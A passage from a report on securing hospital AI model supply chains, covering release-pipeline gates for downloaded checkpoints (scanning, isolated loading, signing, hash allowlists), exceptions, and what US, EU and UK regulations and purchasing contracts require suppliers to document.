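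Vulnerability records can also contain errors. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026) correctly names Trivy 0.69.4 in its written description, but its machine-readable list of affected versions omits that release and includes dozens of older ones, up to 0.34.0. The upper limit seems to come from `trivy-action`, which has its own version numbers. A tool that relied on this list could raise alerts about harmless copies of Trivy and miss the malicious one. GitHub's advisory has the right version in its data, so a tool that reads both sources is safer.

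The SBOM for the triage product in case A would probably not mention Trivy, because an SBOM normally lists what is inside a product, not the tools its maker used to build and scan it. The vendor could have run the malicious scanner on the machine that prepares the hospital's updates and still supplied an accurate SBOM. To find out, the hospital has to ask the vendor for a list of its build tools and an explanation of how it fixes their versions.

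## Placing the checks in a release pipeline

In case B, the engineer loaded a checkpoint long before AppSec knew about it, so a scan at the usual point in the hospital's software pipeline would have come too late. A pipeline for models has to start before the download and continue after the model goes into use.

### What existing guides provide

OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a 2025 white paper building on an earlier one by the telecoms company Ericsson, divides the work into nine stages: planning and design, data engineering, experimentation, pipeline development and testing, continuous integration (automatically building and testing each change), continuous deployment (automatically releasing it), continuous training (retraining on new data), model serving, and monitoring. A product security engineer takes part in all nine. Data scientists work on experimentation and pipeline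 development, and an AI engineer covers planning and everything from continuous integration onwards.

The paper covers downloaded models only briefly. Its list of example tools puts ModelScan under continuous integration, so a hospital that followed the list literally would scan a checkpoint only after a data scientist had experimented with it. The paper recommends approving a model before production and protecting it with a hash, but it doesn't describe a quarantine area, an isolated first load, pass conditions or a procedure for exceptions. It lists two to four people for each stage without specifying who decides, and it leaves out clinical engineering, the hospital team that looks after medical devices.

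The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide is more specific about who decides. It has a table that separates the people who do each task from the person accountable for it. For example, data scientists and security staff verify an open model's origin, and the chief information security officer is accountable for the result. Some rows name two accountable people, such as the chief information officer and the chief information security officer for vendor updates. A hospital should choose one, or each may assume the other has decided.

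### The nine gates

The sequence below combines the two guides with the checks a downloaded model needs. The registry is the hospital's own store of approved models.

| Gate | Pass condition | Owner | Sign of a broken gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The form states the intended use, the risk rating and who is responsible for the model | Head of the clinical group that wants it | Model files on computers with no matching request |
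| Quarantine | Every file is in storage that no clinical or research program can read | AppSec | Research computers downloading directly from a hub |
| Origin and hash | The signature or hash matches one from outside the repository, or AppSec has recorded that none exists | AppSec | Records created after staff had already used the file |
| Format and scan | The weights are in a data-only format, or AppSec has explained every alert and will convert the file | AppSec | No alert on a harmless test file that should trigger one |
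| First load | The model works, and does not try to reach the network, start other programs or read unrelated files | AppSec | A test program on the same machine can reach the hospital network |
| Behavioural tests | Results meet pass marks that staff set beforehand | A clinician who did not build the model | Pass marks dated after the results |
| Signing and storage | The registry holds the model, its AIBOM and all earlier results, and AppSec has signed the model | AppSec | Signed models with missing records |
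| Deployment | The hash of the server's copy is on the current approved list | Clinical engineering | A clinical server running a model that is not on the list |
| Monitoring | Staff review results and security alerts on schedule | Person responsible for the model | Alerts that nobody has opened |

Data scientists do much of this work but own none of the gates, because they would otherwise be approving their own models. Clinical engineering owns deployment because it knows which scanners, archives and devices a new model could affect.

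The request gate determines how much testing a system gets. The Health Sector Coordinating Council provides a form for scoring a system from 0 to 3 on each of five questions. The organ-volume model might score 2 for its effect on patient safety, 1 for influence over decisions, 1 for autonomy, 2 for sensitive data and 1 for possible bias. The total, 7 out of 15, is rated Medium. If surgeons later used the volumes to decide how much liver to remove, the first two scores might each rise by one, bringing the total to 9, which is rated High. A new use therefore needs a new request, even if the model has not changed.

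OpenSSF suggests using a trusted execution environment for the behavioural tests. This is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement linking a model, a test set and a score. The pipeline can then refuse any model whose signed score is too low, and a developer cannot overstate the result. A hospital without this equipment can have someone other than the developer run the tests.

### Isolating the model

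AppSec does the first load on the same kind of temporary virtual machine that it uses to convert a pickle. Inside it, AppSec can run the model in a container with a command like this one:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 1000:1000 --memory 16g \
  -v /quarantine/abdomen-ct-seg:/model:ro \
  -v /public-scans:/scans:ro \
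  -v /first-load-results:/out \
  model-test@sha256:4f0b...77d2 python first_load.py
```

The first line removes the network connection and prevents changes to the container's own files. The next two remove administrative rights and limit memory. The program can read the model and some public scans, and can write only to a results folder and temporary memory. A monitor on the virtual machine records any file the program opens, any connection it attempts and any other program it starts.

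AppSec should do this even for a file that has passed the scan. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* identified several vulnerabilities in Keras's safe mode and in Hugging Face's scanning, so the protections can fail.

The behavioural tests need the hospital's own scans, so the model moves to a second environment that holds patient data but still has no internet connection. Hostile code that activates only on real patient data would have no direct way to send the scans out. In clinical use, the model's server needs to connect only to the image archive, the system that receives its results, and the hospital's registry and security monitoring.

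### Running only approved models

AppSec signs each approved model with a key that data scientists and the training server cannot use. The clinical server then checks the signature every time it loads the model, not only at installation. This guards against one of OpenSSF's example attacks, in which an insider replaces a verified model just before release and the pipeline deploys the substitute.

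Besides checking the signature, the server has to look up the model's hash on the current approved list, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. AppSec can then withdraw a model by removing its hash. If the server cannot reach the list, it should keep running the version it last verified, so that a network fault does not stop a clinical service.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises keeping the weights and configuration of every model version a hospital has deployed. Staff can then return to an earlier version or reconstruct what the model did for a past patient.

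A retrained model goes through behavioural testing, signing and deployment again. If it starts from a different checkpoint, the process begins with a new request. Frequent retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to add poisoned data, so the hospital should check each new batch of scans and labels before using it.

### Case B from request to deployment

Suppose the imaging group starts again from the lab's signed release on October 12, 2026, while AppSec investigates the engineer's old workstation separately. All figures below are invented.

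| Gate | Result | AppSec hours | Other staff hours | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Medium risk; the head of abdominal imaging is responsible | 0.5 | 2 | October 12 |
| Quarantine | 46 files: 4 from the lab, 40 public scans and outlines, 2 for an add-on that smooths outlines | 0.5 | 0 | October 13 |
| Origin and hash | 44 files pass; the add-on has no signature or published hash | 1.5 | 0 | October 13 |
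| Format and scan | 3 alerts on 2 files; AppSec clears the lab's model and blocks the add-on | 5 | 1 | October 16 |
| First load | AppSec converts the model to safetensors and sees no unexpected activity | 4 | 2 | October 20 |
| Behavioural tests | 3 of 300 outlines need major correction; the pass mark allowed 6 | 0.5 | 28 | November 3 |
| Signing and storage | AppSec signs the fine-tuned model | 1 | 0 | November 4 |
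| Deployment | The governance committee approves one exception | 3 | 6 | November 12 |
| Total | | 16 | 39 | 31 days |

The blocked file is a pickle from a personal account. It triggers alerts for `eval` and `getattr`, and AppSec cannot work out what the `eval` instruction runs. The publisher has not replied after two days, so AppSec rejects the file, although nobody has shown that it is malicious. The engineer spends an hour replacing the file with a standard smoothing function from a library the hospital already uses.

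The third alert concerns `functools.partial` in the lab's model. AppSec reads the pickle and finds that the call only sets up the network's layers. PyTorch's weights-only setting still rejects the file, so AppSec converts it on the isolated machine and compares the new copy's results on the public scans with those the lab published. The engineer then fine-tunes that copy.

Testing takes more than half of the 55 hours. A radiologist needs about two minutes for each of the 300 outlines, or 10 hours in all, and another two hours for 24 scans on which the new model disagrees with the engineer's original. Fine-tuning and running the tests take the data scientists 16 hours. The eight days between signing and deployment are mostly spent waiting for the committee's next meeting.

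### The exception

In case B, the imaging server cannot check signatures until its next upgrade. The policy template from the Health Sector Coordinating Council requires a written request for any exception, with a justification, compensating controls (other measures that reduce the risk) and an expiry date. The record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | The server checks the signature and hash each time it loads a model |
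| Reason | The installed software cannot check signatures |
| Remaining risk | Someone with access to the server could replace the model between checks |
| Compensating controls | Read-only model folder; a separate program compares the hash every hour and alerts AppSec to any change |
| Approval | AI governance committee, November 10, 2026 |
| Expiry | January 29, 2027, after the planned upgrade |

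The hospital also has to decide what happens on the expiry date. Switching the model off automatically could disrupt care, but letting the exception continue automatically would make the expiry date meaningless. AppSec can remind the head of abdominal imaging a month in advance. If the upgrade is late, the committee either approves a new exception with a new reason or asks radiologists to go back to measuring organs by hand. Repeated renewals suggest that the rule is impractical or that the hospital needs a different server.

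An unmitigated security risk that could harm patients should not qualify for an exception. The council advises that such a risk rules a system out, whatever its clinical benefit. If clinicians and security staff disagree about a lesser risk, the chief information security officer, the chief medical officer or the privacy officer can take the matter to senior management.

### Blocking, rescanning and the registry

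An engineer close to a deadline can dismiss a warning and let a bad file through, but blocking files on every false alert takes staff time. In the worked case, AppSec spends five hours on three alerts. At that rate, the 50 false alerts a year that a hospital might get from a less precise scanner would take about 83 hours. A reasonable compromise is to block files bound for clinical systems or any computer with patient data, and only warn about files that stay in an isolated research environment. AppSec can run a new rule in warning mode for a month to count the alerts before using it to block files.

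Scanner rules change, so a stored model file that passed one scan may fail a later one. At PickleScan's benchmark speed of about 0.2 seconds per file, scanning 500 files takes less than two minutes, so AppSec can rescan everything after each rule update. It should keep the original downloads for rescanning, because a converted copy no longer contains any code that ran during conversion. An alert on a model already in clinical use should start an urgent review, not an automatic shutdown.

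Rescanning is useful only if the hospital knows where each model runs. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found vulnerable models in more than 21,000 places in code, across more than 5,000 repositories, despite public security advisories. The repositories were general software projects, not hospital systems, but a hospital can have the same problem if a warning reaches AppSec and nobody knows which programs load the model.

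A central registry lets AppSec apply the same rules to every model and withdraw one everywhere at once. It is also an attractive target, because anyone who can change it can change what every clinical server runs, so two people should approve each addition. Research teams work faster when they control their own models, and they can keep that control until a model is ready for patients. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants a formal transition at that point, because even a rigorous research study does not replace the checks for clinical use.

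### A reduced version for a small hospital

A hospital with fewer than 200 beds may have no application security team. The council suggests that such a hospital give AI governance to an existing committee and make one person, perhaps part-time, responsible for coordinating it. The minimum controls include an inventory, a justification for each use, a privacy and security review, and a way to switch the system off.

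For downloaded models, the hospital can simplify the gates with one strict rule: accept only safetensors files and refuse any model that needs its own Python code. This removes most of the scanning and conversion work. The hospital then needs:

1. a request form and a named person responsible for each model
2. a spare computer with no network connection or patient data for the first load
3. a spreadsheet of approved files, with their hashes and sources
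4. a test on 300 local cases for a Medium-risk model
5. a monthly comparison of the hash on the clinical server with the spreadsheet

The rule excludes useful models, including MONAI packages. A larger partner hospital could convert and sign these models, and the small hospital could accept the partner's signature. It would still have to test the models on its own patients. For High-risk uses, a small hospital will probably do better to buy a finished product, because it is unlikely to have the staff for 3,000 test cases and continuous monitoring.

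### Updating a regulated device

The maker of an AI medical device tests a particular combination of model, software and settings. An update changes that combination, so the hospital needs its own change control, a fixed procedure for testing and approving the new version. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends saving the current version and trying the update on a separate server. Staff then compare the results with those of the current version and with the vendor's published figures. If performance falls materially, the hospital does not deploy the update. Otherwise, for a higher-risk system, the hospital can run the new version alongside normal care, without affecting treatment, before staff rely on it.

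The FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make changes that it has described and validated in advance. The council advises hospitals to ask whether a vendor has such a plan and what it covers. A plan to retrain a model on new X-rays might not cover replacing a faulty software library.

Suppose someone reports a serious flaw in a library that the triage product in case A uses to read images. AppSec wants the fix that day. But the new library might round pixel values differently, which could change which X-rays the model flags, so the vendor needs time to test the complete product. The FDA generally does not require a new submission for a change that only strengthens security, so the delay usually comes from the testing. If the hospital replaced the library on its own, it would be running a combination that nobody had validated.

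The hospital can act immediately without altering the product. Clinical engineering can let the triage server receive images from the archive and block all its other connections, including the vendor's remote access. If an attacker could still exploit the flaw, for example through a malicious image, the hospital can switch the product off. Radiologists would then read X-rays in their usual order, and some patients with a collapsed lung would wait longer. Whether to switch it off depends on whether that delay is more dangerous than the flaw.

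The council's guide does not make clear who approves such a fix. It allows delegated approval for routine patches but sends significant changes to software dependencies to the governance committee, and a new version of an imaging library could be either. The committee normally meets monthly, with extra meetings for urgent reviews. A hospital should therefore name in advance one person from AppSec and one clinician who together can approve an urgent fix or switch a system off.

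The conflict is easier to manage for the in-house model in case B. AppSec can install the fix on a test server, rerun the 300 scans overnight and ask a radiologist to review only the outlines that changed.

### How many organisations do this

Hospitals are adopting AI faster than these controls, but the evidence on the controls is weak. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a survey of 120 US health systems by the market-research firm Eliciting Insights, in which 75% used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% in 2025. The survey did not measure security.

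The closest figures are self-reported and come from another market-research company. Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* reports that 29% of respondents had enforced policies on model inventory, lineage and sign-offs, while 48% were still drafting them. Incomplete records of data inputs and model versions were a problem for 37%. A third said unclear ownership between IT, quality and compliance staff slowed their progress.

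Small hospitals also have less money for this work. Advisory Board (2025), reporting on the same survey, found that small hospitals set aside a median of 2.3% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets for AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% at large health systems.

A survey by the hospital group UPMC and KLAS Research found significant gaps in validation and testing environments, according to UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026). It covered just over two dozen health-system leaders, too few for reliable percentages. A hospital without a separate testing environment has nowhere safe to load a model for the first time.

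No independent survey seems to have measured how many hospitals scan downloaded models, load them in isolation or restrict clinical servers to approved hashes. The 29% figure probably overstates how many do, because a hospital can enforce a sign-off policy without doing any of the three.

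## What regulators require suppliers to document

In case A, the hospital depends on what the vendor sends, but most rules require manufacturers to give evidence to a regulator, not to the customer. Legislators also wrote the SBOM rules with ordinary software in mind, so a supplier can often comply without listing a model or its training data.

### Connected medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security duties for makers of "cyber devices". According to the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a cyber device includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The duties took effect on March 29, 2023, and apply to anyone who submits such a device to the FDA through 510(k) or another main route to market. The applicant must:

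- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- release patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks
- give the FDA an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software

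The law sets no patching deadline in days. It lets the FDA add requirements by regulation, but the agency had not done so by mid-2026, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a medical-device security company.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to meet these duties. This final but non-binding guidance was issued on February 3 and replaced a June 2025 version. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as the kind of update the agency uses for minor changes. The FDA considers a device able to connect to the internet if it has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a USB port, even if the manufacturer didn't intend it to be connected.

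The FDA guidance recommends a machine-readable SBOM that covers the manufacturer's own software, third-party software and their dependencies. The manufacturer should also state whether each component is still supported and when support will end. For the basic fields, the guidance refers to an October 2021 document, which predates the AI elements that the G7 group published this year.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep the SBOM current and make it available to users, but Section 524B does not require them to share it with hospitals.

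Neither the statute nor the FDA's SBOM advice mentions model weights or training data. A footnote in the guidance cites a definition of software that could include model weights, since it covers "computer programs and data stored in hardware", but the FDA uses it to explain why programmable logic counts as software, not to decide what belongs in an SBOM. A vendor could reasonably list PyTorch in its SBOM and omit the model that PyTorch loads.

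The guidance could also make a new model look like a minor change. Its examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity include algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged. Retraining often fits that description because it changes only the weights. If the change needs a new submission, the vendor must still supply an SBOM, but the FDA asks for less security documentation than it would for a new way of connecting to the network. A poisoned training run could therefore receive less security review than a new login system.

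In case A, the vendor downloaded its checkpoint around October 2024. If it later submitted the finished product to the FDA, section 524B applies because the product runs on a networked server. The FDA also counts a manufacturer's update servers as related systems, so the vendor's duties extend to the service that delivers updates to the hospital.

### What the FDA asks about models and training data

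The FDA's most detailed questions about AI are in its draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, published on January 7, 2025. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe each model well enough for a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent one. If a manufacturer started from a pre-trained model, it should say how it obtained the model and which dataset the original developer used. Manufacturers should also describe how they store and track versions of their training and test data, the people who labelled the data, and the instructions those people received.

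For case A, this would put information about the hub checkpoint, its training dataset and the labelling contractor in the FDA's file. In the draft, the FDA does not ask the manufacturer to send the same information to hospitals.

The FDA's draft guidance treats data poisoning as a cybersecurity threat. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the FDA wants submissions for cyber devices to address data poisoning, model theft and data leakage, among other threats.

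The FDA does not seem to have finalized the draft yet. It put the final version on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, and it publishes B-list documents "as resources permit" (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). Blue Goat Cyber still describes the document as a draft whose proposals are not current requirements.

Manufacturers may have to answer these questions anyway. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning, since the draft came out, but gives no figures. It also notes that the FDA has recognised a 2025 report, AAMI CR515, which lists 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices, including compromised libraries and third-party components. A hospital can ask a vendor whether the FDA raised such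 questions and request the answers.

In a discussion paper of August 18, 2026, the FDA asks whether foundation-model developers could voluntarily send confidential information about their models directly to the agency in a "Foundation Model Device Master File". Device makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes this as a way around device makers' limited access to proprietary information. The file would help FDA reviewers, but a hospital would learn only that it existed. The discussion paper is not even draft guidance and is not binding.

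### AI supplied with certified health records

One US rule does require developers to give hospitals information about AI. ONC, which runs the federal certification programme for electronic health record software, revised its requirements for decision-support tools in a rule published on January 9, 2024 (ONC, 2024). Developers that supply a predictive tool as part of a certified product must now provide "source attributes", a kind of model card that covers matters such as the tool's purpose, how the developer selected the training data, and test results. The requirement took effect at the beginning of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive.

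The source attributes describe the training data, but they do not have to identify the checkpoint, list hashes or give the origin of each dataset. They also cover only what the health record developer supplies. If a hospital connects another company's sepsis model to its health record system, the record developer does not have to write a model card for that model.

The model-card requirements may soon disappear. The same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing them entirely in HTI-5, which it published on December 29, 2025, and opened for comment until February 27, 2026 (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the requirements would end on the day the final rule appears, with no transition period. HTI-5 was still a proposal in August, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advises developers not to remove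 anything yet. Hospitals should save copies of the existing model cards while developers still have to supply them.

### HIPAA and its proposed update

The HIPAA Security Rule covers electronic patient information wherever a hospital or its business associates hold it, including inside AI tools. It requires a business associate agreement (BAA) and a risk analysis, but it doesn't require a supplier to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM) or name the model it uses. The rule also protects training data that contains identifiable patient information, but doesn't require anyone to list that data as a component.

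In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed stricter security requirements in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. Hospitals and business associates would have to keep a written inventory of their technology assets, with the version, location and person responsible for each, and update it at least once a year. They would generally have 15 days to patch a critical vulnerability. Business associates would also have to confirm in writing every year that they have the required technical safeguards.

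HHS's proposed definition of a technology asset includes software, information and data, so it could cover model weights that a hospital stores itself. In the proposal, HHS also expects organisations to consider AI in their risk analysis. But each organisation would list its own assets, and a vendor would not have to show its list to the hospital. The proposal is not binding unless HHS issues a final rule.

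### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security. They must also tell users what hardware, network and security measures the software needs. The regulation does not mention an SBOM, model weights or training data. For most diagnostic software, an independent assessor called a notified body reviews the manufacturer's technical file, but the hospital has no general right to see it.

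Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, as the triage product in case A probably would.

Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to explain how the manufacturer used pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, and to describe the training data, including its provenance and how it was labelled. This is the clearest legal requirement for the information that the hospital wants in case A, but the manufacturer keeps the documentation for regulators and the notified body. The hospital receives instructions for use, which must cover accuracy, cybersecurity and, where appropriate, information about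 the training data. The Act does not require a hash of the weights or an AIBOM.

The manufacturer may struggle to get this information from its own suppliers. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the manufacturer of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, but it exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The lab that put an image checkpoint on a hub would probably be exempt, but the manufacturer would still have to document the checkpoint, even if the lab never answered its questions.

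These duties do not apply yet. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the duties until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as emergency patient triage, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. The duties may change again, because the European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to change how the Act applies to medical devices.

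Some duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Providers must publish a summary of each model's training content and, unless an open-source exemption applies, give technical information to businesses that build on the model. If a hospital uses a text tool built on such a model, the summary may help it identify large public data sources, but would not show whether any of them contained poisoned documents.

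The Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM for most connected products on the EU market, and most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027. It excludes products under the Medical Device Regulation because that law has its own security requirements. A hospital's office software may therefore face a clearer SBOM requirement than its X-ray triage product. Even for office software, the SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, and the manufacturer does not have to give it to customers. The Act does not mention model weights or training data as components.

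### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and do not require an SBOM or a list of models and datasets. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

In England, a separate NHS standard, DCB0129, requires makers of health IT systems to produce a clinical safety case and a hazard log, even if the product is not a medical device. A careful supplier might include a poisoned model among the hazards, but the standard does not require a list of the model's sources.

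### Whether weights and training data count as components

The table summarises what each text requires. "Not mentioned" means the text does not settle the question, so a supplier could argue either way.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Model weights | Training data | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | In force | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | FDA |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | Not mentioned in the SBOM advice | Not mentioned in the SBOM advice | FDA; the FDA recommends sharing the SBOM with users |
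| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Description of each model and the source of any pre-trained one | Description, including labelling | FDA |
| US health-record certification | In force; removal proposed | Not mentioned | Description, not a list of datasets | Users of the record system |
| HIPAA Security Rule | In force; update proposed | Not mentioned | Protected if it identifies patients, but not listed | None |
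| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Notified body |
| EU AI Act, high-risk devices | From August 2, 2028 | Description of third-party pre-trained systems | Description and provenance | Regulators and notified body |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly from December 11, 2027; excludes medical devices | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Regulators, on request |
| UK device regulations | In force | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None specified |

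### Products that the rules miss

Section 524B does not apply to an older device until its maker files a new submission. Nearly half of FDA-authorised AI devices date from 2023 or earlier. Most of these probably entered review before Section 524B took effect, although some have had new submissions since. The FDA can still act on an older device's security under its general safety powers. A hospital should therefore ask for the date of the latest submission, not the first clearance.

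Some decision-support software falls outside US device law. Congress excluded software that meets four criteria, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Among other things, the software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, and it must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA widened its enforcement discretion, under which it chooses not to enforce the device rules, to include some tools that offer only one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). If the maker files no submission, section 524B does not require an SBOM. The EU has no matching exclusion and treats most software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a device.

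Ambient documentation tools, which draft notes from recorded consultations, usually reach US hospitals without FDA review because their makers present them as record-keeping or administrative software. In that case, the only document the law guarantees is a BAA. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribing is stricter, saying that a product that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. Device law would then apply, but the supplier would still have no duty to list the product's models.

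An in-house model has no supplier with a duty to the hospital. The CT model in case B analyses medical images, so it does not qualify for the US exclusion for decision support. It is less clear how far device law covers a model that a hospital builds only for its own patients, but the duties in section 524B begin only when someone files a submission. EU law lets a hospital make and use its own device if no equivalent product meets its patients' needs. The hospital must meet the general safety requirements, keep documentation and publish a declaration. It cannot pass the device to another organisation, which would make it harder for a large hospital to supply converted models to a smaller one.

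The final table sets out the minimum for each type of product. A hospital that wants more has to get it through the contract.

| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| New connected medical device | FDA receives an SBOM and a vulnerability plan, and the maker must provide patches; the hospital has no right to the SBOM | The hospital receives IT security requirements; from August 2, 2028, also AI Act instructions |
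| Older device with no new submission or major change | No SBOM under section 524B | The hospital receives IT security requirements |
| Decision support outside US device law, supplied with a certified health record | The hospital receives source attributes, unless a final rule removes them | Usually a medical device, as above |
| Decision support outside US device law, bought separately | A BAA if the supplier handles patient information; no evidence about the model | Usually a medical device, as above |
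| Ambient documentation tool outside device law | A BAA; no evidence about the model | A public summary of training content if the tool uses a general-purpose model |
| In-house model | Nothing from a supplier; the hospital keeps its own records | Nothing from a supplier, unless the base is a general-purpose model; the hospital documents the device and publishes a declaration |

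## Writing supply-chain requirements into healthcare purchasing

None of the main US, EU or UK rules requires a supplier to give a hospital the hashes of its model files, and a US hospital has no legal right even to a medical device's SBOM. A hospital that wants this evidence has to make it a condition of purchase. Suppliers are most willing to provide it while still competing for the contract. In case A, the contract for the triage product arrived for signature before AppSec had seen anything, so the hospital was about to lose most of its leverage.

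### Bringing AppSec in early

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) includes a template purchasing policy. Under it, whoever requests a product must state in the contract-management system whether it uses AI. If it does, the hospital can't buy it until the information security, IT and compliance departments have approved it.

The policy works only if the requester knows the product contains AI and says so. Help Net Security's *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026) describes a survey of healthcare leaders by Paubox, an email-security company. Nearly nine in ten said their compliance or security teams routinely check any AI-written code that handles patient data before staff start using it, but seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling such data without IT or security knowing. Staff had made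 those tools themselves, but an undeclared purchase would also miss its review.

The hospital can add triggers that don't depend on the requester:

- Procurement tells AppSec about every purchase of software that will run on the hospital's network or handle patient data.
- The privacy office tells AppSec about every new BAA.
- Renewals go through the same review, because suppliers add AI to products the hospital already has.
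- Free trials need the same form as purchases, because they create no purchase order.

AppSec's questions belong in the request for proposals, the document that invites suppliers to bid. *10 questions to ask health tech AI vendors before signing*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also recommends asking in writing at that stage. Every bidder then answers the same questions, and the hospital can attach the winner's answers to the contract.

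AppSec's findings can still get lost between departments. In the council's table of responsibilities, the chief information security officer is accountable for assessing the vendor, the general counsel for the contract, and the chief information officer for deployment. One shared list of gaps helps keep the findings from getting lost. Before anyone signs the contract, each gap should become a clause, a delivery test or a risk that a named person accepts.

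### The guide's seven phases

The council released the guide on April 15, 2026, according to its announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026). The guide is voluntary and divides the life of a purchased AI product into seven phases.

| Phase | What the hospital does | Main supply-chain step |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Justification | Decides whether it needs AI and rates the impact of a failure | Find out which AI components and third parties are involved |
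| 1. Vendor evaluation | Sends questions and checks references | Get an SBOM and an AIBOM, or equivalent documents; ask about the vendor's own suppliers |
| 2. Contract | Negotiates terms and the BAA | Secure notice of updates, and the right to delay or reject them |
| 3. Implementation | Tests the product outside clinical use and trains staff | Check the integrity of pre-trained models and training data |
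| 4. Monitoring | Tracks performance and vendor updates | Test each update before it reaches patients |
| 5. Incident response | Contains problems and recovers, with the vendor's help | Hold the vendor to agreed notice and support |
| 6. End of life | Replaces or retires the product | Have the vendor destroy hospital data, including any embedded in model weights |

In phase 3, the council wants a threat model before the product goes live, listing the ways an attacker could misuse the system and a control for each. For language-model products, the council bases the threat model on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, an open security project's list of common weaknesses, which includes supply-chain compromise and poisoned data or models. The council advises hospitals to adapt the approach for other kinds of AI, such as the imaging model in case A.

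Phase 4 covers the problem that some vendors' updates reset a hospital's custom settings to the defaults, which can weaken authentication or widen access to data. A hash check of the model file would miss this, because the file could still be exactly the one the vendor approved. The council recommends checking the settings after every update and planning for the period before staff have restored them.

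### Rating the purchase

The hospital assigns one of four impact levels in phase 0, which determines how much evidence it asks for.

| Level | The council's examples | Controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Word prediction, meeting scheduling | Basic security and privacy review |
| Medium | Decision support where the clinician decides, coding assistance | Validation and monitoring plans; contract terms on updates and incidents |
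| High | AI-driven triage, automated dosing recommendations | Full questionnaire; formal evaluation; tested fallback |
| Critical | AI-controlled ventilators, autonomous diagnosis | Clinical safety case; possible independent assessment |

The triage product in case A might score 2 for patient safety, 2 for influence on decisions, 1 for autonomy, 2 for data sensitivity and 1 for possible bias. That totals 8, the top of the Medium range, but the council's definitions list AI-driven triage as High. The council tells hospitals to use the higher level when the two conflict, so the product is rated High.

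The council's governance guide gives staffing prediction as an example of Medium risk, but its third-party guide lists enterprise-wide staffing AI as Critical. The two entries may refer to systems of different scope, so a hospital should record why it chose a risk level.

The ratings are less useful for supply-chain risk because they mostly measure the harm from a wrong output. A predictive keyboard on a clinician's tablet is Low by the council's definition, and would stay Low even if it scored the maximum 3 for data sensitivity and 0 for everything else. But a malicious update to that keyboard could copy everything the clinician types, including passwords. AppSec should therefore also rate what each product can reach, and ask its questions about files and updates whenever that includes patient records or administrators' passwords.

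### Notice periods

The guide gives example notice periods, but some of them conflict.

| Event | Period in the contract phase | Period elsewhere in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 30 days' notice | The same |
| Urgent security patch | 72 hours' notice | Delivery within 72 hours, in the advice on contract clauses |
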